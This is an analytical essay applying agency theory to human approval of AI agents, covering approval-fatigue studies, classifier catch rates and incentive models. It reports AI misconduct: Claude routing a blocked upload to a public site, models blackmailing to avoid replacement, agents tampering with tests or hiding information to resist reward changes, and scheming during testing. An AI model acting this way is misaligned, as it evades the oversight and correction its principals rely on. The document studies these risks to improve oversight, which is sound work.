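### What people do when agents ask permission

The most uncertain figures in the example are the shares of errors the overseer catches. Most studies of real approvals record how often people approve and how carefully they say they look, but don't measure the share of errors they catch.

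*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four ways software developers oversee AI agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing what it has done. Watching falls between step-level and trajectory-level approval, because the agent doesn't wait for permission but the developer can still stop it partway through.

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's actions toward watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI system. In Claude Code, its coding tool, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude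 starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but differently. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions are only partial evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, because they show that users were paying attention but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

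Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. If the shop's work were typical, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic couldn't see its customers' wider systems.

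Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This difference supports the idea that people give plans more thought. However, people may reject a plan because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many errors they catch.

The 97% is equally hard to interpret. In the shop example, an overseer who made no mistakes would approve 98% of steps, because only 2% are wrong. The steps people take to avoid approval requests are better evidence that they are tired of approving. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

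Researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of it to the number of roles a user must play at once. The user pursues their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and trying to foresee their consequences.

### What people say about their approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

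People reported giving more attention to riskier requests, as the shop example suggests they should. In the survey, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission to delete files, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive even though it was working in a confined environment. This interviewee prefers to do any justified deletion personally.

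*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Checking the finished work carefully and checking the steps carefully therefore seem to be separate habits. This matters because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

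Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, and heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

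According to agency theory, the choice of oversight should depend mainly on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% could include individual developers' judgments about particular tasks, so developers may still take the task into account. But the result suggests that personal habit strongly influences how closely people supervise agents.

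Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, careless answers and suspected bots.

### How many dangerous actions people catch

In a controlled study, researchers can plant a bad action and count how many people stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

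Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a separate AI classifier to examine each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands. It is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little in this study, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

These results come from Anthropic's own announcement that auto mode would become the default for many users, and the numbers may well differ elsewhere. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files. The dangerous commands in the study were also obvious, while the shop's mistake is harder to spot. The shop may have asked for the old database to be deleted, and the command is wrong only because the copy is missing some records. A classifier that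 looks for destructive commands the user didn't request could let it through. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business depends on.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

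| How the participant gave permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Answered only the requests that an AI model passed on | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set four rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules let participants use permissions as delegation theory recommends, by deciding beforehand and sticking to the decision, but most did not. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to decide during the day, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 themselves.

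Fewer requests didn't make people more careful in this experiment. The AI model forwarded all seven unrequested actions and only three others to participants, who still approved almost half of the seven. This counts against the example's assumption that one request gets much more attention than 20, although 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

These results warrant caution because approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake. Some of those actions were useful, and nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan also recruited extra participants for only the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other two groups.

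*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effects of stronger reviewer fatigue. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, then becomes less reliable with each further request. An agent proposes 125 actions, most of them risky, and another AI model decides which ones to send to the reviewer. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64% to 72% of the actions, depending on the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25 requests, 42% of dangerous actions got through at the best setting, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything.

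This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data on real people. In Anthropic's study, reviewers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending them fewer requests may not be enough to make them reliable.

### The shop's costs with a less attentive overseer

The invented catch rates are far higher than those Anthropic measured. If the shop's overseer caught only 17% of wrong deletions instead of 90%, reviewing the deletion and the whole run would cost $210 instead of $64. Plan review, at $119.50, would then be the cheapest option in the table. Reviewing the deletion and the whole run costs less than plan review only if the overseer catches more than about 62% of wrong deletions.

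Reviewing a very costly step can be worthwhile even if the review catches few errors. At a catch rate of 17%, the $5 review of the deletion prevents $34 of expected loss. Reviewing both the plan and the deletion would cost $107.50 in total, less than reviewing the plan alone. But that figure depends on plan review halving the error rate, which none of these studies measured.

The shop could also raise the catch rate by changing what the overseer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

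Similarly, Wu and colleagues found in a survey that developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. When the shop's agent asks to run a deletion command, it could also show that the old database has 48,212 records and the copy has 48,207. The overseer would then have a good reason to refuse, even without understanding the command.

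An agent that can't take one step may look for another way to the same result, so an overseer who rejects a single command has not necessarily prevented its effect. In one incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

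### Which approval level each condition favors

Some of Eisenhardt's propositions need to change when the choice is between levels of approval. An AI agent can't share a loss, so a principal who dislikes risk should veto the steps that could cause the largest losses. When a person's goals conflict strongly with the principal's, this favors paying for results because the payment changes what the person wants to do. Approval doesn't change an AI agent's goals, so it is better to give the agent less discretion, as in the delegation model.

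Applying the conditions to each step usually makes more sense than applying them to the whole job. The shop's result is easy to measure, which favors trajectory-level approval for the 19 reversible steps, but the deletion needs its own approval. When two conditions conflict, the overseer should first ask whether any of the harm could still be undone if an error were discovered late.

| Condition | Level of approval it favors | Reason |
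|---|---|---|
| A step is irreversible and costly | Step-level, for that step | A later review comes too late |
| The principal has reliable records of conduct | Trajectory-level, judged by the full record | The overseer can judge conduct without interrupting the run |
| Outcome uncertainty is high | Trajectory-level, judged by the full record; step-level if bad luck could cause lasting damage | One result reveals little about how well the agent worked |
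| The agent is averse to risk | None in particular | An AI agent needs no payment for bearing risk |
| The principal is averse to risk | Step-level, for the steps with the largest possible losses | A veto can prevent a loss that the AI agent could not repay |
| Goal conflict is high | Narrow permissions, with step-level approval for anything outside them | The agent may depart from an approved plan or game the measure of its result |
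| Task programmability is high | Plan-level, with software checking that the agent follows the plan | An overseer with the right expertise can recognize the correct steps in advance |
| Outcome measurability is high | Trajectory-level, judged by the result | A cheap and reliable check of the result makes most step reviews unnecessary |
| Programmability and measurability are both low | None is reliable, so limit the agent to reversible work | The overseer can judge neither the steps nor the result |
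| The principal has a long record with the same model | Plan-level or trajectory-level, with fewer step reviews | Past runs show which steps tend to go wrong, but a new model needs a new record |

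## How far a theory of paid human agents fits AI systems

Economists developed agency theory to describe people. The theory usually assumes that the agent has their own interests, responds to pay and faces a penalty for breaking the agreement. It also usually assumes that the principal knows every action open to the agent and reasons at least as well as the agent does. Some of these assumptions fit AI agents loosely and others hardly at all, which affects how reliable Eisenhardt's propositions are when applied to AI.

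### Whether an AI agent has interests of its own

An employer can guess what an employee wants, such as money, free time and a good reputation, and build incentives around it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, says that AI agents arguably lack this self-interest. He cites Lemley and Casey's remark that robots do not necessarily care about money and maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize. Developers might be able to give an AI agent a financial interest of its own, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver warns that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

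Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. They can discourage disloyalty, such as a chief executive getting rich at the shareholders' expense. But an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which a bonus would not fix.

Whether an agent is incompetent or has conflicting goals affects which steps an overseer should check. An incompetent agent makes mistakes whether or not a step is reviewed, but an agent with conflicting goals has a reason to save its misconduct for steps that nobody reviews.

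AI agents can also act against their principals without wanting money. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Anthropic reported. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Lynch and colleagues built the conflict into the test, so their results show that models can act this way but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

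*Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) describes a more ordinary source of conflict, which is that most users work with a model someone else has already trained. The model may follow its developer's training faithfully and still not do what the user wants. Discussions of AI safety often assume a simpler case with one designer and one AI system.

A principal who wants to change an AI agent's incentives therefore has to find out what they are. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, say that the principal must either understand what "motivates" the system or assume that it responds to human-style incentives. They also note that a model's behavior can change when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. Holmstrom's principal could calculate the right bonus because the agent's preferences were known and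 stable, but a shop using an AI agent can't rely on its preferences being known or stable.

### Whether a promise of pay changes anything

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Jipu Su tested how incentive language affects real models. He wrote 60 office tasks that a program could check, 15 each in scheduling, combining table data, answering questions from documents, and planning. Each task ran under four conditions, for 240 runs in all. In two conditions, the instructions told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success.

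Su also varied the resources. With standard resources, a cheaper model had one attempt at each task and a limited reasoning budget. With enhanced resources, a stronger model with a larger budget handled the more valuable tasks, and agents could retry any failed task once, with feedback.

| Instructions | Resources | Tasks completed correctly | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Standard | 90.0% | 1 |
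| Bonus and job at stake | Standard | 86.7% | 1.1 |
| Neutral | Enhanced | 100% | 4.8 |
| Bonus and job at stake | Enhanced | 100% | 4.5 |

The promise of a bonus had no detectable effect. The first two rows differ by two tasks out of 60, and a gap at least that large would be likely by chance if the wording made no difference (*p* = 0.62). However, the test could have missed a modest effect, because the cheaper model had a perfect or near-perfect score on every type of task except scheduling, so only 15 tasks left much room for change.

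Su treats the enhanced resources as part of an incentive system in which an agent earns better tools through good work. But the agent in this experiment didn't earn them, and a stronger model and a second attempt would raise the success rate even if the agent did not respond to incentives.

The result fits Su's view that a contract is an incentive only if the agent can act on it. A shop changes very little by promising its AI agent a reward, but withdrawing the agent's access to a database limits what it can do.

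Phelps and Ranson tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simple online shopping task where the principal's goals conflicted with the model's existing tendencies. Both agents overrode their principal's objectives. Agency theory predicts that an agent's conduct will depend on what the principal can find out. When they changed who knew what, GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier alignment. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence that the response varies between models than of how a current model would behave.

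### Would more capable agents take more?

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how society might gradually lose control of AI. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants. Christiano feared that companies and governments would pursue easy measures until these no longer matched what people cared about. He also feared that AI systems that seek influence would spread, and that many of them might eventually fail or turn on people at once.

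The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large economic literature on agency does not support this fear. An agent whose knowledge and actions are partly hidden can earn "agency rents", which are pay beyond what the principal would otherwise have to offer. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If so, a principal who gets twice as much value from the work would lose about twice as much to agency problems and still be better off.

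Hanson adds that economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubts that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off. He thinks anyone who claims that AI is radically different has to argue for it.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined whether the literature could settle the dispute. Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually high agency rents, because AI agents could earn ordinary rents across many jobs and later use the influence they had gained against people. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends their wages on a gun and shoots their employer. The employer's terrible loss has nothing to do with how much the employee was overpaid.

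Hanson's argument about rents therefore doesn't rule out Christiano's scenario, but models of rents could still help estimate how much influence AI agents might gain. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall with competition, which could be intense because AI systems are easy to copy. It is also unclear what it would mean for today's systems to collect rents. Their owners would take most of the income, and an agent switched off after each run can't save anything.

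### Who enforces the contract?

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* answers Hanson's royal example with real cases. Edward V of England was deposed and probably killed by his protector, Richard III. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions punish serious abuse. If institutions could not restrain powerful AI agents, most of that literature would not apply to them.

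A list of deposed rulers leaves out the advisers who stayed loyal. To show that a large gap in ability is dangerous, Armstrong would need evidence that advisers overthrew child rulers more often than adult ones. His narrower point still stands, because Hanson's evidence comes mostly from settings where someone can punish the agent.

Carlier and Davidson agree that most models assume someone can enforce the contract. They think the assumption is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems help with enforcement. They also argue that people would stop using AI agents if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. This argument is weaker, because an agent that could evade enforcement might also hide the evasion, and competition could keep people using a system they distrusted.

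For now, the law can hold liable the people and companies around the AI agent. Gabison and Xian explain that a business can be liable for negligent supervision if a reasonable investigation would have revealed that its agent's conduct would harm others. They also describe the view that harm from AI agents should fall under product liability, which can apply to any company in the supply chain. These rules give suppliers and users reasons to be careful, but they don't give the AI agent a reason to behave well during a run.

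One reply to Armstrong is that legal enforcement isn't the main obstacle, because people usually delegate to software by determining what it does, not by signing a contract with it. On this view, the "contract" is the system's motivation, and the system enforces the contract by acting on that motivation. An employee can read a contract and decide to break it, but an AI agent is not separate from its motivation in the same way.

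The reply moves the difficulty back to training. A developer specifies a reward, and training produces a model whose behavior scored well on the training tasks. The model may have learned a goal that differs from the reward, and the reward may differ from what the developer wanted, in which case perfectly enforcing the wrong motivation would not help the principal.

### A reward function as a contract with gaps

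Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are almost never complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions, the rules that assign scores to an AI system's behavior, are almost never complete either.

Contracts and the goals given to AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. People drafting contracts can't think of everything, and covering a rare case may cost more than it seems worth. Courts can't verify some facts, just as developers don't know how to make a system learn some goals. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

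Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to move boxes across an empty room. When the robot is put to work, a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Courts and social norms supply these terms, so the written contract doesn't have to include them.

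Adding "don't break vases" to the reward would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. But the vase might also be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict how the relevant community would judge an action and count likely condemnation against it, rather than systems with one community's norms built in.

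Language models learn from a great deal of text about how people judge one another, so they have more information about those judgments than the robot does. But a model may predict that people would object and still give the objection too little weight. In the incident Anthropic described, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site. Most employees would have understood that "share this report" didn't include making it public.

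Requiring approval is another way to fill gaps. A shop can't list every unwelcome thing an agent might do while moving customer records, but it can require the agent to ask before doing anything outside a short list. The shop settles the missing term when the situation arises, as parties to a contract do when they renegotiate.

When an employer wants to renegotiate a contract, the employee can refuse the new terms unless the employer offers something in return. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic AI system might likewise resist a change to its reward. It could withhold information that would lead people to rewrite the reward, or people might have to "buy out" the old one. They describe these ideas as speculative.

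They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could indicate alignment. This would work if intervention hindered a badly aligned system more than a well aligned one, much as a demanding qualification can identify able workers because others find it harder to earn. But if developers reward asking, a badly aligned system can learn to ask about harmless steps. An overseer would learn more from whether the system asks before consequential steps.

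### Actions the principal has not imagined

In most agency models, the principal doesn't know which action the agent took but does know every action it could have taken. Holmstrom's repairman can work more or work less, but he can't do something the owner has never heard of.

Carlier and Davidson think this assumption makes the literature a poor guide to AI accidents. They use an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The people would have forbidden this if they had thought of it, but a model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst leaves out the danger that they won't think of it.

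A few economists have modeled principals who are unaware of some actions their agents can take. In one such model, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of later ones, so the worker does this and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson think such models teach little, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that economists find supply-and-demand analysis useful even though its conclusions also follow quite directly. He said that anyone who thinks unawareness is crucial should contribute models of it.

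Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful, but an overseer can't use this one to estimate how likely an AI agent is to find an unforeseen action. The disagreement is about that likelihood, which depends on the system and its surroundings.

The problem helps explain why a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If a shop only forbids an AI agent from deleting the old database, the agent could still overwrite it with blank records. Allowing the agent only to read the database rules out both actions, even if nobody thought of overwriting. This protection still depends on the software enforcing the limit. Carlier and Davidson note that economists who study permissions assume that the limits hold, so their models can't show whether a capable AI system would get around them.

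### Agents more capable than their principals

Hanson is correct that economic models usually assume very rational agents, but that rationality only helps them choose from a short list of options. A perfectly rational repairman in such a model will find exactly the level of effort that suits him best, but more intelligence wouldn't help him invent a new way to cheat, because the model doesn't include any.

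Principal-agent models usually assume that the principal is as rational as the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and asked several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study principals who reason better than the agent, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. The literature therefore offers little evidence either way about people supervising AI agents that reason better than they do.

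Carlier and Davidson also warn that results depend heavily on the details of the economic model. For example, monitoring an agent indifferent to risk is valuable only when the agent can't pay for losses. They therefore do not expect a single answer to how large AI agents' rents would be.

Kolt expects monitoring to become harder as AI agents work faster, at greater scale and in less intuitive ways. Some of their work, such as making business decisions for an online store, will also be hard to evaluate. He cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price's observation that it is circular to rely on people to monitor systems designed to outperform people.

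Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring. Kolt considers this promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor and people may trust the combined system too much. He adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent or punish them. This objection applies less to step-level approval, which can block an action.

The circularity is also only partial, because people can often check an answer that they could not have produced, as when a shop counts the records in a new database. Supervision is hardest when checking the work takes as much ability as doing it.

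### AI agents that delegate to other AI agents

An AI agent can be a principal too. The shop's agent might create one subagent to copy the customer records and another to compare the copies with the originals. Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such systems as principal-agent problems, because the subagents know things that the supervising agent doesn't and may have different goals.

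The supervisor of an AI system may lack information for several reasons. Each subagent works from its own text and tools, and may leave some of what it learns out of its report. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the supervising agent may be unable to read everything its subagents have read. Neither a person nor another model can reliably interpret a model's internal computation, and its written reasoning may be incomplete.

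Better logs would reduce the problem but not remove it. Rauba and colleagues argue that a supervisor that had to examine everything would gain little from delegating. But the supervisor may not need to, since it can keep full logs and read them only after a bad result, or compare a subagent's report with files that another program has recorded.

Rauba and colleagues also use agency theory to classify scheming, in which an AI system deceives people while pursuing goals they don't share. Hidden action is when a model in use secretly works against its principal, and adverse selection is when a model behaves well in tests to gain trust and later exploits it. Economists use "adverse selection" for problems that arise when one side conceals what it is like before an agreement, and the standard example is a used-car seller who hides a fault.

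The second classification requires a moment when the parties make an agreement. Rauba and colleagues admit that the idea of a contract is unclear for a language model and suggest treating the model's public release as that moment. This comparison is useful in practice because tests before release and monitoring after it address different risks.

Their proposed remedies come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. They describe a mechanism as a rule that limits the possible outcomes, combined with a set of payments or penalties. The limits carry over easily to AI agents, since a supervisor can refuse a subagent access to the old database. The payments are much less certain to work. Rauba and colleagues expect AI agents to act like economic agents because developers train them to optimize an objective.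 However, training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent without guaranteeing that the finished model tries to maximize anything, and Su's models did not visibly respond to the promise of a bonus.

Delegation also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Gabison and Xian point out that making only the coordinating agent liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. Kolt cites the common law rule that an agent may usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. A shop could similarly require approval before its AI agent creates other agents or hires a person.

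### Does goal conflict favor judging results?

According to Proposition 7, high goal conflict favors an outcome-based contract. An agent who shares the principal's goals will do what the principal wants without a bonus, but one who doesn't needs an incentive. This argument assumes that the agent can earn the reward only by producing the result.

In the programming example, careful work costs the agent $30 and succeeds 80% of the time, while careless work succeeds 50% of the time. The $30 is a simple measure of goal conflict, or how much the agent would rather not do what the principal wants. If the agent can also tamper with the tests, it can make the job always appear successful.

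Let *k* be the cost of careful work, *p* and *q* the success rates of careful and careless work, and *t* the cost of tampering to the agent. The bonus must be at least *k*/(*p* − *q*) to make careful work worthwhile. With that bonus, the agent prefers careful work to tampering only if

*t* > *k*(1 − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)

| Cost of careful work, *k* | Smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile | Agent tampers if tampering costs less than |
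|---|---|---|
| $10 | $33 | $17 |
| $30 | $100 | $50 |
| $60 | $200 | $100 |

A stronger conflict requires a larger bonus, which makes tampering more attractive. If tampering costs the agent $60, payment by results works when careful work costs $30 but fails when it costs $60. Proposition 7 then reverses, because the agents that most need an incentive are also the most likely to tamper with the measure.

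Greater capability lowers *t*. A weak agent may be unable to alter the tests, while a strong one may find doing so easier than fixing the software. Christiano expected an influence-seeking system to be "aggressively gaming whatever standard you applied".

Training doesn't involve wages, but a similar problem arises. If a developer scores every apparent success as 1, careful work averages 0.8 and successful tampering scores 1. If the developer instead scores detected tampering as −1, careful work scores higher on average only if the developer catches tampering more than 10% of the time.

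In Su's simulation, when nobody checked the result, a bonus for reported success left the true success rate almost unchanged (54.7%, compared with 54.4% without it), but the payments turned the principal's gain into a loss. This follows from Su's assumptions, under which an unchecked agent tries to overstate its success about 82% of the time, whether or not a claim pays, and a bonus gives it little reason to work harder. The real models he tested overstated their success on at most one task in 60, although the tasks were short and a program checked every answer.

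In such cases, judging conduct is safer than judging results only if the agent can't tamper with the evidence of its conduct. A log that the agent can edit is as vulnerable as the tests. When the agent is highly capable and its goals conflict strongly with the principal's, the principal should worry less about which measure to reward than about what the agent can access.

When the agent's goals conflict little with the shop's, Eisenhardt's reasoning makes the choice between behavior-based and outcome-based contracts depend mostly on the cost of paying the agent to bear risk. An AI agent needs no such payment, so the shop can choose the cheapest check that would catch an honest mistake in time.

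### Long relationships with short-lived models

According to Proposition 10, a long relationship favors a behavior-based contract because the principal learns about the agent and becomes better at judging its conduct. AI suppliers often replace their models every few months, which may not leave enough time for this learning.

Suppose a shop wants to be 95% confident that its AI agent makes a wrong deletion in fewer than 1% of runs. It needs about 300 runs without a wrong deletion, which takes 60 weeks at five runs a week. If the supplier replaces the model after 17 weeks, the shop has seen only 85 runs. Even if none of them went wrong, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3.5%.

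The supplier can learn much faster. With 1,000 similar customers, it would see 300 runs in less than half a day. Because many copies of an AI agent can be watched at once, unlike a single employee, the length of the relationship is a poor guide to how much anyone knows about the agent. The supplier's record helps the shop only if the supplier can detect errors, shares what it finds and has customers doing similar work. The record is also weaker evidence about a model that behaves well in order to earn trust.

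Long relationships influence people in a second way, because someone who expects more work has a reason not to lose it. Su includes this in his model. Suppose a contractor gains $50 from each careful job and $80 from a careless one, but always loses the client after a careless job. Being careful is worthwhile if the chance of another job after each careful one is at least 37.5%, which is the extra $30 from carelessness divided by $80.

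An AI agent that earns nothing has no financial reason to keep a relationship going, although its supplier does. In Su's simulation, removing the benefit of a continuing relationship changed the return on resources by only 0.1%. Su attributes this to the bonuses and checks, which already made effort worthwhile, so continuity may still matter in other settings. Su also warns that an AI agent with a stake in continuing could learn to protect itself from being shut down. Principals would therefore do better to use the relationship to gather evidence than to reward the AI agent with continued use.

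Proposition 10, read in reverse, suggests judging a new agent by its results. This would be dangerous for a shop whose new model can delete records, because the first bad result could be permanent. Su instead proposes a ladder of permissions, in which the agent starts by only reading files and then earns permission to draft documents, send messages and run code. Spending money or deleting files needs the principal's approval every time. A confirmed incident moves the agent back down the ladder.

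A shop could also move the agent down the ladder whenever the supplier replaces the model. The shop doesn't have to wait another 17 weeks to rebuild the record if it has kept copies of the 85 earlier jobs. It can run the new model on all of them and compare the results before giving the model access to anything live.
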